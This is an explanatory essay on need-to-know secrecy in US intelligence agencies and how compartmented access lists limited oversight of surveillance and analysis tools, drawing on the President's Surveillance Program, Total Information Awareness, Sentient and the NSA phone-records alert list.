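# Need-to-Know Secrecy and the Oversight of AI Analysis Tools in Intelligence Agencies

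## How agencies divide secrets, and who checks them

Intelligence agencies share secrets on a need-to-know basis. A security clearance makes a person eligible for secret information, but the person receives a particular secret only if an assigned task requires it. Agencies apply this rule to the names of agents, the designs of satellites, and software, including analytic AI. Here, analytic AI means programs that sort, score, link, translate or summarise intelligence, chiefly those that learned to do so from data.

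An access list can therefore determine who knows that such a program exists, who knows what data it uses, and who knows where it goes wrong. The people left off the list sometimes include the lawyers, auditors, judges and legislators whose job is to check the agency. Most of what the public knows about this comes from the United States, where leaks, lawsuits and declassification have made much of the system public.

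### From clearance to compartment

Suppose an analyst named Hobbs joins the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, to work on arms smuggling. Each classified paper she handles has one of three levels. Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), officials mark a document Confidential if they expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if they expect serious damage, and Top Secret if they expect "exceptionally grave damage". An official in significant doubt about the level must choose the lower one, and nobody may classify a paper to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment. Officials may classify information about intelligence methods and the "vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems", among other subjects, so a list of a program's known faults can be as secret as the program itself.

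Hobbs first needs a clearance. Investigators look into her money, travel and foreign contacts, and an official decides whether to trust her. A clearance alone doesn't give her access to classified information, as the Congressional Research Service's primer *Security Clearance Process* (2023) explains at the start. She must also sign a non-disclosure agreement and have a need-to-know. President Obama's order defines this as a determination "within the executive branch" that she requires specific information for a lawful and authorised government function. In daily work, the colleague who holds the document makes that decision. Whatever her clearance, he can refuse her a paper on Korean missiles that is classified only Secret, because she works on smugglers.

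Access to much of what the NSA collects is further restricted. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US agencies, keeps a class of secrets called sensitive compartmented information. The definition in ODNI's *Protection of Classified National Intelligence, Including Sensitive Compartmented Information* (2013) covers material about or derived from "intelligence sources, methods or analytical processes", which is broad enough to include analysis software.

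These secrets are organised in a hierarchy, with control systems at the top, such as SI for intercepted communications and HCS for human sources. Each control system is divided into compartments, which are bodies of information with their own access lists, and some compartments are divided into sub-compartments. Under ODNI's *Controlled Access Programs*, admission to a control system does not give someone access to everything beneath it. Hobbs, already admitted to SI, still has to apply for the compartment that holds intercepts from one port. The compartment's programme manager judges her need-to-know and must answer within five business days, giving reasons for any refusal. She can appeal a refusal, ultimately to the Director of National Intelligence.

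If the manager agrees, the agency reads her in. A security officer briefs her on what the compartment protects, and she signs another non-disclosure agreement. ODNI's *Glossary of Security Terms and Definitions* (2008) makes both steps a condition of access. Her name then goes into Scattered Castles, a register that other agencies use to verify what she may see.

Some compartments restrict access further. A "bigot list" admits people by name or by post, and a billet list limits how many can be admitted. If a compartment is unacknowledged, insiders may not confirm to anyone outside it that it exists. Hobbs's right of appeal is of little use there, because she won't apply to join a compartment she has never heard of.

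A special access programme is any arrangement that protects information more strictly than its classification level normally requires. The intelligence agencies call theirs controlled access programmes, and Hobbs's compartment is part of one. Only a few senior officials may create a special access programme. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary rules will not protect it. The Obama administration told them to keep the number of programmes to "an absolute minimum" and to review each one every year.

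An agency can also mark a report so that nobody may forward it without the agency's consent, which is called originator control. If Hobbs finds a CIA report with that mark and thinks an FBI agent in Newark should read it, she has to ask the CIA first. Without the mark, she may send it to anyone who meets the access conditions. For unmarked reports from before 28 June 2010, however, ODNI's *ICD 710* generally requires her to ask first.

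### What compartments protect and what they cost

Need-to-know rules limit the damage a spy or leaker can do, because people can betray only the secrets they can reach. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network that the government had opened widely after 2001 so that agencies could share information. Most of the cables had nothing to do with Iraq, and a strict need-to-know rule would have kept them out of Manning's reach. Short access lists also help after a leak, because investigators have fewer suspects. But the rules don't stop a spy whose job requires access to the secrets. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold Moscow the names of its traitors from 1985, worked in Soviet counterintelligence and needed to know many of those names for his job.

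The case against need-to-know secrecy rests mainly on the attacks of 11 September 2001. The 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated them, reported in 2004 that agencies upheld a "need-to-know" culture when they should have promoted a "need to share" one. It blamed incentives, because an officer who shared a secret risked prosecution or discipline and gained very little. The CIA had been tracking one of the hijackers but never distributed some of its reports about him. Thomas Kean, who chaired the commission, later said most members felt that the agencies would have prevented the attack if they had talked to each other, though nobody can test that claim.

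Twenty-two years later, the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026) looked at how the balance had shifted. It discusses two cases from 2009. Before Major Nidal Hasan killed 13 people at Fort Hood, he had been in contact with a known terrorist in Yemen, and not every agency had that information, which looks like the old failure to share information. A month later, Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab tried to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit. In that case, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center already had the relevant reports, and the White House blamed, among other errors, incomplete or faulty searches of their databases. Wider access would not have helped analysts who already had access but searched badly.

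The committee judges that sharing has "greatly improved" since 2001, partly because technology gave analysts across the agencies access to more reports. It also describes a recent decline in sharing, as agencies put more of their analysis into internal products that their own leaders can read but other agencies cannot. It gives no figures for either trend, so its assessment is best read as the judgement of well-placed people.

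Sokolski (2023), of the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, a small research group outside government, takes a harsher view in *Over-classification*. He argues that excessive secrecy protects wasteful duplication and keeps useful material from the people who need it. For example, American units in Afghanistan bought lower-resolution commercial images because the government's own imagery was too highly classified to share with allies in time. His evidence is mostly officials' complaints, and much of it concerns military space programmes. But he gives one good example that shows the system can be loosened. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, found that it was using 65 classification guides, merged them into one within five months, and told staff to consider whether classifying something would help or hurt the mission.

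### The overseers

Need-to-know secrecy complicates both sharing among analysts and access for the people who check their work. The law gives each group of overseers access to different information.

| Overseer | What they may see | Where access stops |
|---|---|---|
| Agency lawyers and compliance staff | Whatever they need to advise on or check a programme | Someone has to read them in |
| Inspectors general (IGs), the internal watchdogs who audit and investigate, and report to the agency head and Congress | By statute, the agency's records and staff | The CIA director, for example, can halt an inquiry to protect vital national security interests, but has to give the intelligence committees the reasons within seven days |
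| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), federal judges who approve and supervise certain surveillance in secret | The government's applications, its proposed rules and its reports of violations | The judges usually hear only the government's side |
| House and Senate intelligence committees | The president has to keep them "fully and currently informed" | The same law allows for the protection of especially sensitive sources and methods |
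| "Gang of Eight": the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on both committees | Covert actions that the president judges too sensitive for the full committees | They usually attend without staff |
| Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), which reviews counterterrorism programmes | Relevant agency records, including classified ones | Congress closed covert action to it in 2015 |

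(A covert action is an operation abroad in which the government means to hide its own role.)

These rights are strong on paper, but the definition quoted earlier limits them in practice because it lets the executive branch decide who has a need to know. Members of Congress and federal judges need no clearance, because their office makes them eligible for access. Their staff do need one, and ODNI assigned the director of the CIA to decide who in the legislative and judicial branches may have compartmented information. Lawyers inside the agencies depend even more on permission. The White House chose which of them could know about the President's Surveillance Program, the warrantless collection that began in 2001.

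Senators have many other duties and need staff to help them examine a technical system in detail. Sokolski reports that even the professional staff of the committees responsible for special access programmes rarely gain access to them, and that those who do face too many programmes to oversee effectively. An agency head may also limit the access of the Information Security Oversight Office, the National Archives unit that polices the classification system, to its director and one employee for a special access programme. For the most sensitive programmes, only the director has access.

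President Trump removed three of PCLOB's members in January 2025, which left it without a quorum. The 9/11 Commission called congressional oversight "dysfunctional", and the House Intelligence Committee wrote in 2026 that the need for stronger oversight had only grown. It favours bringing the committees that authorise intelligence programmes closer to the ones that fund them. The House committee has an interest in this change, which would give it more say over money, but it may still be right.

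### Sections 702 and 215

Two surveillance laws supply much of the data behind the tools that have come to public notice.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, let agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026), the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification with rules for choosing targets and for handling and searching the communications collected. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC) reviews the certification and its rules and can approve them for up to a year, so its judges rule on procedures and never on individual targets. McDaniel (2026), in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, reports that the program collects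 the communications of hundreds of thousands of foreigners a year, and cites the government's claim that more than 60% of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results.

Because foreigners write to Americans, the agencies collect Americans' messages as well. Minimisation rules govern how long an agency may keep these messages, who may read them, and when it must remove a name before passing a report on. A query is a search of data already collected, and a US-person query uses a term tied to an American, such as a name or an email address. The long dispute over Section 702 is about whether a US-person query should require a warrant, as civil liberties groups argue. According to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*, a federal appeals court opinion in 2019 and a district court ruling in December 2024 lent support to that argument, while the FISC has rejected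 it.

Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026. Collection can continue until March 2027 (Brennan Center, *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027*), because the FISC reportedly approved another year of it in March 2026 and existing approvals remain valid after the law expires. The House Intelligence Committee wants to restore the law and have it come up for renewal less often. Sledge (2026) reported in November, in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that the committee's senior Democrat, Jim Himes, was pushing for renewal before the new Congress sits, over the objections of privacy advocates. As of 18 November, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), it was still undecided whether renewal would go into the annual defence bill.

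Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 let the FBI seek FISC orders for business records relevant to a terrorism or spying investigation. From 2006 the court accepted a very broad reading of "relevant", and phone companies gave the NSA daily records of Americans' calls in bulk. The records included phone numbers, times and durations, but not the conversations themselves. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015 and let Section 215 expire in 2020.

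### Capability knowledge and mechanism knowledge

Suppose Hobbs has a tool that ranks phone numbers. She types in a smuggler's number and gets back a list of fifty others, each with a score. After a month she knows which requests work and what a typical list looks like. This is capability knowledge, which means knowing what a user can ask of a system and what its outputs look like.

Mechanism knowledge covers the system's data sources, rules or training, settings, tests and known failures. The engineers behind Hobbs's tool know that the score counts calls over ninety days and gives extra weight to calls at night. They also know that taxi dispatchers rise to the top in tests because so many people call them, and that one phone company's records stopped arriving in March. Hobbs may catch a taxi dispatcher by looking up the number, but she is unlikely to notice the missing records because her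 screen gives no sign that a number is absent from the list.

A lawyer checking the tool would have other worries: whether the ranking draws on Americans' call records, and whether the system searches data for which the FISC has set special rules when Hobbs types in an American's number. The screen looks the same either way, so the lawyer needs to know how the tool works to tell whether the search is legal.

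Under need-to-know, Hobbs readily gets capability knowledge, since she cannot work without it, but much less of the other kind. The names of the companies that supply the records may be the most closely guarded fact in the compartment. She can hunt smugglers on most days without knowing them, so a manager who withholds them from her is applying the rule correctly.

To reduce excessive secrecy, the 9/11 Commission proposed separating the substance of a report from the details of its source, so that the substance could be shared more widely. This works because an officer who knows the source can vouch for the report. A ranked list from an AI tool also needs someone to vouch for it, and that person has to know how the tool produces the ranking. The access list determines how many people know this and whether any of them work outside the team that built the tool.

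## Who may know that a tool exists

The fullest public account of how an access list works in practice concerns the President's Surveillance Program, the NSA's warrantless collection from October 2001 to January 2007. Congress ordered a review of the program in 2008. The inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the ODNI then wrote the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) and a classified report in three volumes (2009). The Justice Department released the classified report in April 2015, with many passages blacked out, after the New York Times sued for it.

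### Who controlled the list

Within two weeks of the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney asked whether the NSA could do more against terrorists. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, said existing law allowed nothing more, and Cheney told him to work out a solution with David Addington, Cheney's counsel. Addington drafted an order, and Hayden was the only person from the NSA who helped. President Bush signed it on 4 October 2001 and renewed it every month or two for more than five years.

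The order let the NSA intercept the content of some calls and messages and gather metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom and when. The summary volume of the classified report (2009) describes the tool used to analyze these records. An analyst entered a suspect's phone number or Internet address, and the tool returned the suspect's contacts and then the contacts of those contacts. This tool is far simpler than software that learns from data, but the question of who may know about it is the same.

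Hayden could admit operational staff at the NSA, the FBI and the CIA to the programme, and he later delegated that power to its manager. He needed the White House's approval to admit members of Congress, FISC judges or the NSA's own inspector general. According to Alberto Gonzales, then White House counsel, President Bush personally decided whether to admit each lawyer or other person outside operations. It was therefore far easier to admit people who would use the programme than people who would check it. When the first order arrived, Hayden explained it to 80 to 90 people and promised to do what the president had authorised and "not one photon or electron more". At that time, at most two people in the Justice Department outside the FBI knew about the programme.

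The dates below come from the summary volume and a timeline in the annexes by the Inspectors General of the DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI (2009).

| Who | When they gained access |
|---|---|
| John Ashcroft, Attorney General | 4 October 2001, the day he certified the first order as lawful |
| Robert Deitz, the NSA's general counsel | 4 October 2001 |
| John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel | October 2001 |
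| The senior member from each party on both intelligence committees | 25 October 2001 |
| James Baker, whose Justice Department office takes surveillance applications to the FISC | January 2002 |
| The FISC's presiding judge | 31 January 2002 |
| The NSA's inspector general | 13 August 2002 |
| Jack Goldsmith, the new head of the Office of Legal Counsel | 17 November 2003 |
| James Comey, Deputy Attorney General | Early 2004 |
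| The first lawyers who handled terrorism prosecutions | Mid-2004 |
| The other FISC judges | January 2006 |
| Jay Bybee, Yoo's superior, and Larry Thompson, Comey's predecessor | Never |

So few people read the orders that even an important provision could go unnoticed. As written, the first order allowed the NSA to intercept calls that began and ended inside the United States. Hayden had helped prepare it, but he told the inspectors general that he hadn't realised this until Addington raised it at a meeting about renewal. He said he told Addington that the NSA would not collect such calls because it was a foreign intelligence agency.

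### One lawyer's opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel advises the executive branch on what the law permits. Its lawyers normally review each other's drafts closely, and the office's Senate-confirmed head knows about every opinion it issues. Yoo worked alone on the opinions for this programme. On 2 November 2001, four weeks after collection had started, he completed the first opinion that dealt directly with the programme. He acknowledged in the memorandum that it had not gone through the office's usual editing and review, and he attributed this to time pressure and the sensitivity of the subject.

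Bybee ran the office from November 2001 to March 2003 but learned what his deputy had been doing only years later, from the press. He told the Justice Department's inspector general that he was "surprised" and "a little disappointed". Ashcroft asked the White House to let Thompson and his own chief of staff into the program, but it refused. Gonzales recalled that Ashcroft had called the arrangement "inconvenient", but Gonzales himself never sensed that it affected the quality of the advice. Ashcroft and Yoo did not give interviews for the review, so nobody has established how hard Ashcroft pressed the White House.

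Yoo left in May 2003, and the White House picked another Justice Department lawyer, Patrick Philbin, to replace him as the programme's adviser. Philbin read Yoo's opinions and found that they argued that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act didn't bind the president in wartime, without mentioning a section of the act written for wartime. That section lets the government skip warrants for 15 days after Congress declares war, which suggests that Congress meant to restrict wiretapping after that. Yoo had also left out *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court's leading case on the limits of presidential power in wartime. A colleague could have spotted these legal gaps without knowing anything about the NSA's equipment.

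Philbin and Goldsmith also found that Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe some of what the NSA was doing, so they couldn't serve as legal cover for it. The officials who released the reports blacked out which activities these were. According to a leaked draft of the NSA inspector general's report, which the Guardian published in 2013, the Justice Department would not support the bulk collection of Internet metadata. Ashcroft wrote in May 2004 that he had been certifying the programme under a "misimpression" of those activities. He and Yoo had both been read in since October 2001. They knew that the programme existed and roughly what it was for, but they didn't know enough about how it worked to answer the legal question, which depended on those details.

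Philbin had to push for Goldsmith's admission, and Addington made him justify the request. When Goldsmith asked to bring in Comey, he wrote in his notes that Addington and Gonzales "bristle[d]". Once Comey had the facts, he agreed with Philbin and Goldsmith. In March 2004, while Ashcroft was in intensive care, Comey, as acting Attorney General, refused to certify the programme. Gonzales and Andrew Card, the president's chief of staff, went to the hospital to get Ashcroft's signature but left without it. The next day Bush renewed the programme on Gonzales's certification. Comey, Goldsmith and the FBI's director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. Within a week Bush agreed to change some of the programme's activities and drop others.

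The Justice Department's inspector general called it "extraordinary and inappropriate" to rely on one lawyer for the legal analysis, and concluded that the lack of review contributed to an analysis that was at minimum "factually flawed". He believed the White House's control over access undermined the department's ability to do its legal work in the early phase.

The objections from Philbin, Goldsmith and Comey suggest that secrecy mattered, even though the White House might have found several lawyers who agreed with Yoo, and three senior NSA lawyers told Hayden within days that the order was lawful. All three objectors were Bush administration officials, and Goldsmith went on to defend much of the programme on different legal grounds, so their objections did not come from opposition to surveillance. They objected after comparing the opinions with the activities, which nobody outside the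 original circle had been in a position to do. A short list also allows the person who controls it to choose the adviser. Bybee described Yoo as "the White House's guy" on national security.

The NSA's lawyers had the reverse problem, since they knew the operations but could not see the Justice Department's reasoning. The annexes record that neither Deitz nor the NSA's inspector general was allowed to read Yoo's 2001 opinion. According to the leaked draft, Addington refused Deitz's request but read him a few paragraphs by telephone. When the inspector general asked in December 2003, Addington told him that the request should come from Hayden, so the next day the inspector general wrote to Hayden asking him to make it. The inspector general and the general counsel eventually saw drafts of the opinions that replaced Yoo's in 2004. Each side took some comfort from the other's approval. The NSA's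 lawyers had written no opinion of their own, partly because the Attorney General had already certified the programme, and Hayden said that the Attorney General's signature had assured him that it was lawful.

### The inspector general, the judges and the prosecutors

The programme ran for ten months before the NSA's inspector general was admitted to it. Deitz said the president would not allow it any earlier. Hayden thought it would have been inappropriate to admit the inspector general before operations had settled down and while nobody knew how long the programme would last. Hayden recalled that when he did want the inspector general admitted, he had to "make a case" to the White House.

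The inspector general's office then carried out ten reviews of the programme's controls and three investigations of specific incidents. In December 2002 the inspector general advised Hayden to put in writing who had authority to run the programme. In March 2003 Hayden issued the first such letter, and the inspector general recommended that he report violations of the orders to the president. In 2005 the inspector general's staff compared the list of American phone numbers and Internet addresses that managers had approved for interception with the list actually under interception. The lists did not match because some targets had stayed on after managers ordered their removal and others were there because of typing errors. The staff could detect this because they had both lists, but an analyst reading the intercepts would have had no obvious way to do so.

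Baker found out about the programme by accident, when he came across "strange, unattributed" language in a surveillance application and pursued it until the White House told him about the programme. He then argued that the FISC had to know, because tips from the warrantless programme were appearing in applications for warrants. Ashcroft and Hayden briefed the presiding judge, Royce Lamberth, in January 2002, and made clear that they weren't seeking his approval. His successor, Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, asked how far the president's authority went. Yoo prepared a letter that she could read at the White House but not keep. She later said that it described the law broadly but didn't analyse the specifics of the programme.

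Kollar-Kotelly told the Justice Department to remove anything derived from the programme from its applications and to warn her if the removal weakened the case for a warrant. This gave her some protection against approving warrants based on warrantless collection. To comply, Baker had to ask his lawyers to gather facts and change their filings without telling them why. He told them they need not sign anything that made them uncomfortable, and he sometimes had to reassign a case when a lawyer declined. Kollar-Kotelly asked unsuccessfully for other judges to be told about the programme, and she handled a growing number of terrorism applications herself until she began sharing them in November 2004. The inspectors general found no case in which the government lost surveillance of a target because of these procedures. The problems they identified were the workload and an avoidable risk to the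 court's trust in the department.

The secrecy may also have harmed criminal defendants. Prosecutors must hand over evidence that helps the defence, but a prosecutor who doesn't know that the NSA intercepted someone's calls won't search those intercepts for it. The Justice Department knew of this issue by 2002 and assigned it to Yoo in 2003, but no lawyer who handled terrorism prosecutions gained access until the middle of 2004. The department's inspector general recommended that it consider re-examining past cases for material it should have disclosed. The public versions don't show whether such material existed.

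### The congressional briefings

By the NSA's count, Hayden and his successor held 49 briefings for members of Congress and their staff, 17 of them before the New York Times revealed part of the programme in December 2005. In the early years they briefed mostly the senior members of the two intelligence committees. On 10 March 2004, a few hours before the visit to Ashcroft's hospital room, they extended the briefings to the full Gang of Eight to tell the leaders that the Justice Department was refusing to approve the programme. Nobody invited the Justice Department to the briefing. Gonzales later testified that the leaders had agreed that the programme should continue, but Nancy Pelosi, Jay Rockefeller and Tom Daschle, who had all attended, denied that there was any such consensus. The inspectors general did not interview the leaders, so the dispute remains unresolved in the public record.

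Hayden told them that no member of Congress had ever suggested stopping the programme. He also said that he had done more than "flip through slides" and that each session had lasted as long as the members had questions. His account deserves some weight because the members were experienced and could have objected in private.

A handwritten letter to Cheney from Rockefeller, then the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, shows why silence is weak evidence of approval. Rockefeller wrote it on 17 July 2003, the date of one of the briefings in the NSA's timeline, and published it after the programme became known. He explained that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult his staff or a lawyer about what he had heard, so he felt unable to evaluate the activities fully, let alone endorse them. He kept a sealed copy as proof that he had raised the concern.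 His account is compatible with Hayden's, because a senator who cannot evaluate a programme is in no position to demand its end.

After the story became public, the White House allowed more people to be briefed. In March 2006 the NSA briefed a seven-member Senate subcommittee and committee staff, and the programme continued.

### Tips without a source

Only some of the people who used the programme's results were on its access list. When the NSA's analysis connected an American phone number to a suspected terrorist, it sent the FBI a report known as a tipper. A small FBI team with access to the programme rewrote the tipper at the Secret level, removed anything that would reveal its source, and sent it to a field office "for lead purposes only". Agents could not use the information in court or in a warrant application.

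An agent in the field might therefore receive a phone number and an instruction to find out whether its owner had links to terrorism. Some tippers concerned a suspect's direct contact, and others a contact two steps away. Without the details, an agent would struggle to tell a number that a suspect called every night from one that belonged to a restaurant. Agents complained that the reports said too little about what the person had supposedly done, and some doubted that a tip was enough to open an investigation. Managers in the field offices objected that the programme's special status stopped them from ranking its leads against their other work. Early on, the FBI told the NSA that it was sending too many tips. Hayden replied that he had meant them as background and had never expected agents to chase each one, and the NSA adjusted how many it sent.

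Usually, an agent searched databases, perhaps interviewed the subscriber, found no connection to terrorism and closed the lead. The FBI generally kept what it had learned about the subscriber anyway.

In 2006 the FBI studied a sample of tips from October 2001 to December 2005 and found that 1.2% were significant, meaning that they helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists. A second study covered all the leads from a period beginning in August 2004 and found no significant contributions. Mueller said that a low hit rate was no reason to dismiss a programme, which is fair, since uncovering one real plot could justify many wasted interviews. Neither study shows how many more tips would have been useful if agents had known where they came from, and most numbers linked to a suspect's phone will belong to innocent people whatever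 the agent knows. The inspector general asked field agents whether the ban on using the tips in court had damaged any cases, and none could name one. He concluded that the programme had some value but generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work.

CIA officers gave more direct evidence that the access list reduced the programme's usefulness. At first, a disproportionate number of the CIA people on it were senior managers, and too few were the analysts who would do the work. Those with access received one briefing and no further training. Many told the CIA's inspector general that the lack of training surprised and frustrated them, and that they would have used the programme more if they had understood its capabilities. Much of the reporting they received was vague or lacked context, so they turned to other sources that were quicker and easier to use.

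The secrecy also hid the programme's successes. The NSA disguised the source of many reports, so analysts at the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center often didn't know when they were reading the programme's results. Hayden acknowledged that they probably failed to appreciate its value as a result. Neither the NSA nor the CIA had a system for tracking what became of the reports. When the inspectors general asked for examples of success, officials at every agency tended to cite the same few cases.

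Secrecy also affected the case for renewing the programme. Before each renewal, CIA analysts wrote an assessment of the terrorist threat. The first analysts had no access to the programme and did not know what the assessments were for. After they finished, the CIA director's chief of staff added a paragraph, originally supplied by a White House official, recommending that the president authorise the surveillance. Later drafters knew the purpose, and their colleagues nicknamed the documents "scary memos". The assessments described the danger but did not routinely evaluate whether the programme was reducing it.

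### The defence of a short list

Gonzales said that the president wanted the programme to be a "close hold" because it was so important. The basic argument for secrecy is that a terrorist who learns which communications the NSA can reach will stop using them. President Bush made this argument publicly in December 2005, when he said that the newspaper's disclosure had given enemies information they should not have. In late 2001 officials expected another attack at any moment, and the first order lasted only 30 days. Hayden's explanation for leaving out the inspector general depends on these circumstances, and it is reasonable for the first month or two, because an agency can't build a full system of review around a programme that may end in four weeks.

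Supporters can also point to the controls inside the NSA. Its lawyers worked with the operators daily, and one analyst said the programme involved more documentation than anything else she had worked on. In 2006 the inspector general's staff examined a random sample of the American phone numbers and addresses under interception and found a documented link to terrorism for every one. They concluded with 95% confidence that at least 95% of all such targets had one. The office never found intentional misuse. These are good results, but they come from audits that the White House had at first prevented, and the audits tested whether the NSA followed the president's orders, not whether those orders were legal.

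The defence gets weaker with time. Bush signed 43 orders, and by about the tenth it was hard to call the programme temporary. The Justice Department's inspector general thought the government should have started moving it under the FISC's authority earlier. The move took place in stages from July 2004 to January 2007. The judges approved most of the collection in some form, although one later rejected the government's theory for intercepting content. The court orders also created problems with the phone records, and these came to light in 2009.

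The White House's choices about whom to exclude are even harder to defend on security grounds. Thompson, Bybee and the NSA's inspector general all held highly trusted positions and handled similar secrets. Adding them to a list that already included a roomful of NSA staff would have increased the risk of a leak very slightly. Keeping people out carried a risk too. Thomas Tamm, a lawyer in Baker's office who never had access, told Newsweek in 2008 that he had noticed some applications taking an unusual route to a single judge, and that colleagues would refer only to "the program". He became convinced that it was illegal and called the New York Times.

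### Total Information Awareness after 2003

In his letter to Cheney, Rockefeller wrote that the briefing had reminded him of Total Information Awareness. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research arm, had begun that project in 2002 under John Poindexter, a retired admiral who had been President Reagan's national security adviser. The project aimed to build software that could search huge collections of records, such as travel bookings and purchases, for patterns that might reveal a terrorist plot. The agency discussed it openly, and the public reacted fiercely.

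Congress cut off the programme's funding in September 2003. The defence appropriations act for 2004 bars spending on the programme or any successor, but exempts "processing, analysis, and collaboration tools" for counterterrorism, as described in a classified annex. The act limits the use of those tools to military operations abroad and to foreign intelligence work conducted wholly overseas or wholly against people who are not US citizens. Anyone reading the public law could therefore learn that some analysis tools would continue in secret, and under what restriction, but not their names.

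In February 2006 the reporter Shane Harris, relying on former officials and documents he had obtained, wrote in National Journal that two of the project's main parts had moved to a research office at the NSA's headquarters under new names. The prototype system that tied the project's tools together became Basketball. Genoa II, software to help analysts and policymakers anticipate attacks, became Topsail. At a hearing that month, Senator Ron Wyden asked whether parts of the project had moved to the intelligence agencies. Hayden, by then deputy to the Director of National Intelligence, said he would prefer to answer in closed session.

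The White House decided which members of Congress could know about the President's Surveillance Program, but Congress itself wrote the exception that preserved these search tools, so at least the members who dealt with the annex knew what they were funding. The outside researchers, journalists and privacy groups who had been examining the project while it was public lost access. Harris later reported that the project's research into privacy safeguards, the part critics had most wanted, did not survive the transfer.

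### Sentient

The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates American spy satellites, has an analysis system called Sentient that never had a public phase. The official record is mainly documents the office has released with most of the substance blacked out. They show that the office was asking companies for papers on the idea in 2010 and that the programme reached its first research milestone in 2013, but the description of the milestone is missing.

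The fullest press account, by Sarah Scoles in The Verge in 2019, describes Sentient as a system that takes in many kinds of data, works out what is normal, and helps decide where satellites should look next. A spokeswoman for the office told her that it catalogues normal patterns, detects anomalies and helps forecast what adversaries might do, but gave no example of a pattern or an anomaly. This gives outsiders little capability knowledge, since they cannot learn from it which data the system uses, how often it raises a false alarm, or whether an analyst reviews its choice before a satellite turns. The secrecy has an obvious justification, because an adversary who knew what counted as normal could try to appear normal. The released documents don't reveal how many overseers have access to those details, so nobody outside can judge whether Sentient's access list has the same gaps as the one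 that Addington and Gonzales controlled.

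## Why the NSA misdescribed its own phone-records system

In May 2006 the NSA's bulk collection of phone records moved from the President's Surveillance Program to the authority of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. This time the overseers were cleared to know about the collection. Judges renewed it every few months, Justice Department lawyers attended briefings, and the NSA's inspector general reviewed the controls. But they all relied on a false description of how one part of the system worked, which the NSA repeated in its reports to the court until December 2008.

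### The alert list

The NSA kept each day's phone records for five years. The court's main condition for searching them was that, before starting a search from a phone number, NSA staff needed facts giving rise to a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with one of the terrorist groups in the order. They could not base their suspicion of an American solely on speech or other activity that the First Amendment protects. Once a number passed this test, an analyst could trace its contacts up to three steps out.

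The condition mattered because almost all the records concerned people not suspected of anything. In the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009), Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this alone would ordinarily justify refusing the government's request. The court had agreed only because officials swore that the collection was vital and because strict rules controlled access to the records.

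Before the court became involved, the NSA had built a tool called the alert list. The fullest account is in the Department of Justice's *Memorandum of the United States in Response to the Court's Order* (2009), with an attached sworn declaration by Keith Alexander, then the NSA's director. Software compared each day's new records with a list of numbers that interested counterterrorism analysts. It sent an alert if a foreign number on the list had been in contact with a number in the United States, or if an American number on the list had been in contact with a foreign one. As an example of a contact worth catching, Alexander cited one between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a September 11 hijacker in San Diego.

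The NSA filled much of the list with numbers it was already targeting under its general powers to collect foreign intelligence. To target a foreign phone under those powers, an analyst only had to judge that it was likely to produce useful intelligence, a lower standard than the court's. The list therefore had two parts, one for numbers that had passed the court's test and one for numbers that had not.

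Suppose a phone in Karachi called a phone in Ohio. If the Karachi number had passed the test, the software automatically traced its contacts through the stored phone records. If it hadn't, the software still sent an alert, but traced contacts only through collections that the court's order did not cover. A supervisor could then try to show that the number met the test. The NSA hid the Ohio number in the alert until January 2008, then let analysts see it so they could decide which alerts to pursue first.

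On 15 January 2009 the list held 17,835 telephone identifiers (phone numbers or codes for handsets and SIM cards). Only 1,935 had passed the court's test, so the NSA was comparing nearly 16,000 unapproved identifiers with Americans' call records every day.

The practical harm was probably smaller than those figures suggest. The NSA reviewed the 275 reports it had issued from the phone records since 2006 and found none that began with an unapproved number. In one case an unapproved number had set off an alert, but a supervisor approved it before anyone traced its contacts. Still, nobody had asked the court to authorise the daily comparison, and it had not done so.

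### The misreading of "archived data"

The order allowed "access to the archived data" only after a number had passed the test. At the NSA, "archived" usually described data in the databases that analysts searched. New records went through several processing steps before they reached those databases, and the alert list ran during those steps.

On 25 May 2006, the day after the first order, the NSA's operations staff sent its lawyers draft procedures for carrying it out. The draft described the comparison with incoming records, and a close reader could have worked out that some numbers on the list had not passed the test. One of the lawyers approved the procedures the same day. She added a reminder that analysts had to meet the court's standard before opening the archived data, and copied the sentence from the order into a footnote. She evidently took the rule seriously but did not think it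 applied to the alerts.

*Understanding Footnote 14* (DeLong and Hennessey, 2016) gives the best defence of this reading. John DeLong was the NSA's director of compliance from 2009 to 2014, and Susan Hennessey had been one of its lawyers. They compare the incoming records to a stream and the stored records to a pool. Lawyers generally assume that every word in an order has a purpose, so the judges' use of "archived" suggests that they did not mean all the data.

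Walton replied that this interpretation "strains credulity". The NSA decided where and when to store the records, so under this interpretation it could have avoided the court's main safeguard by searching the data before filing it.

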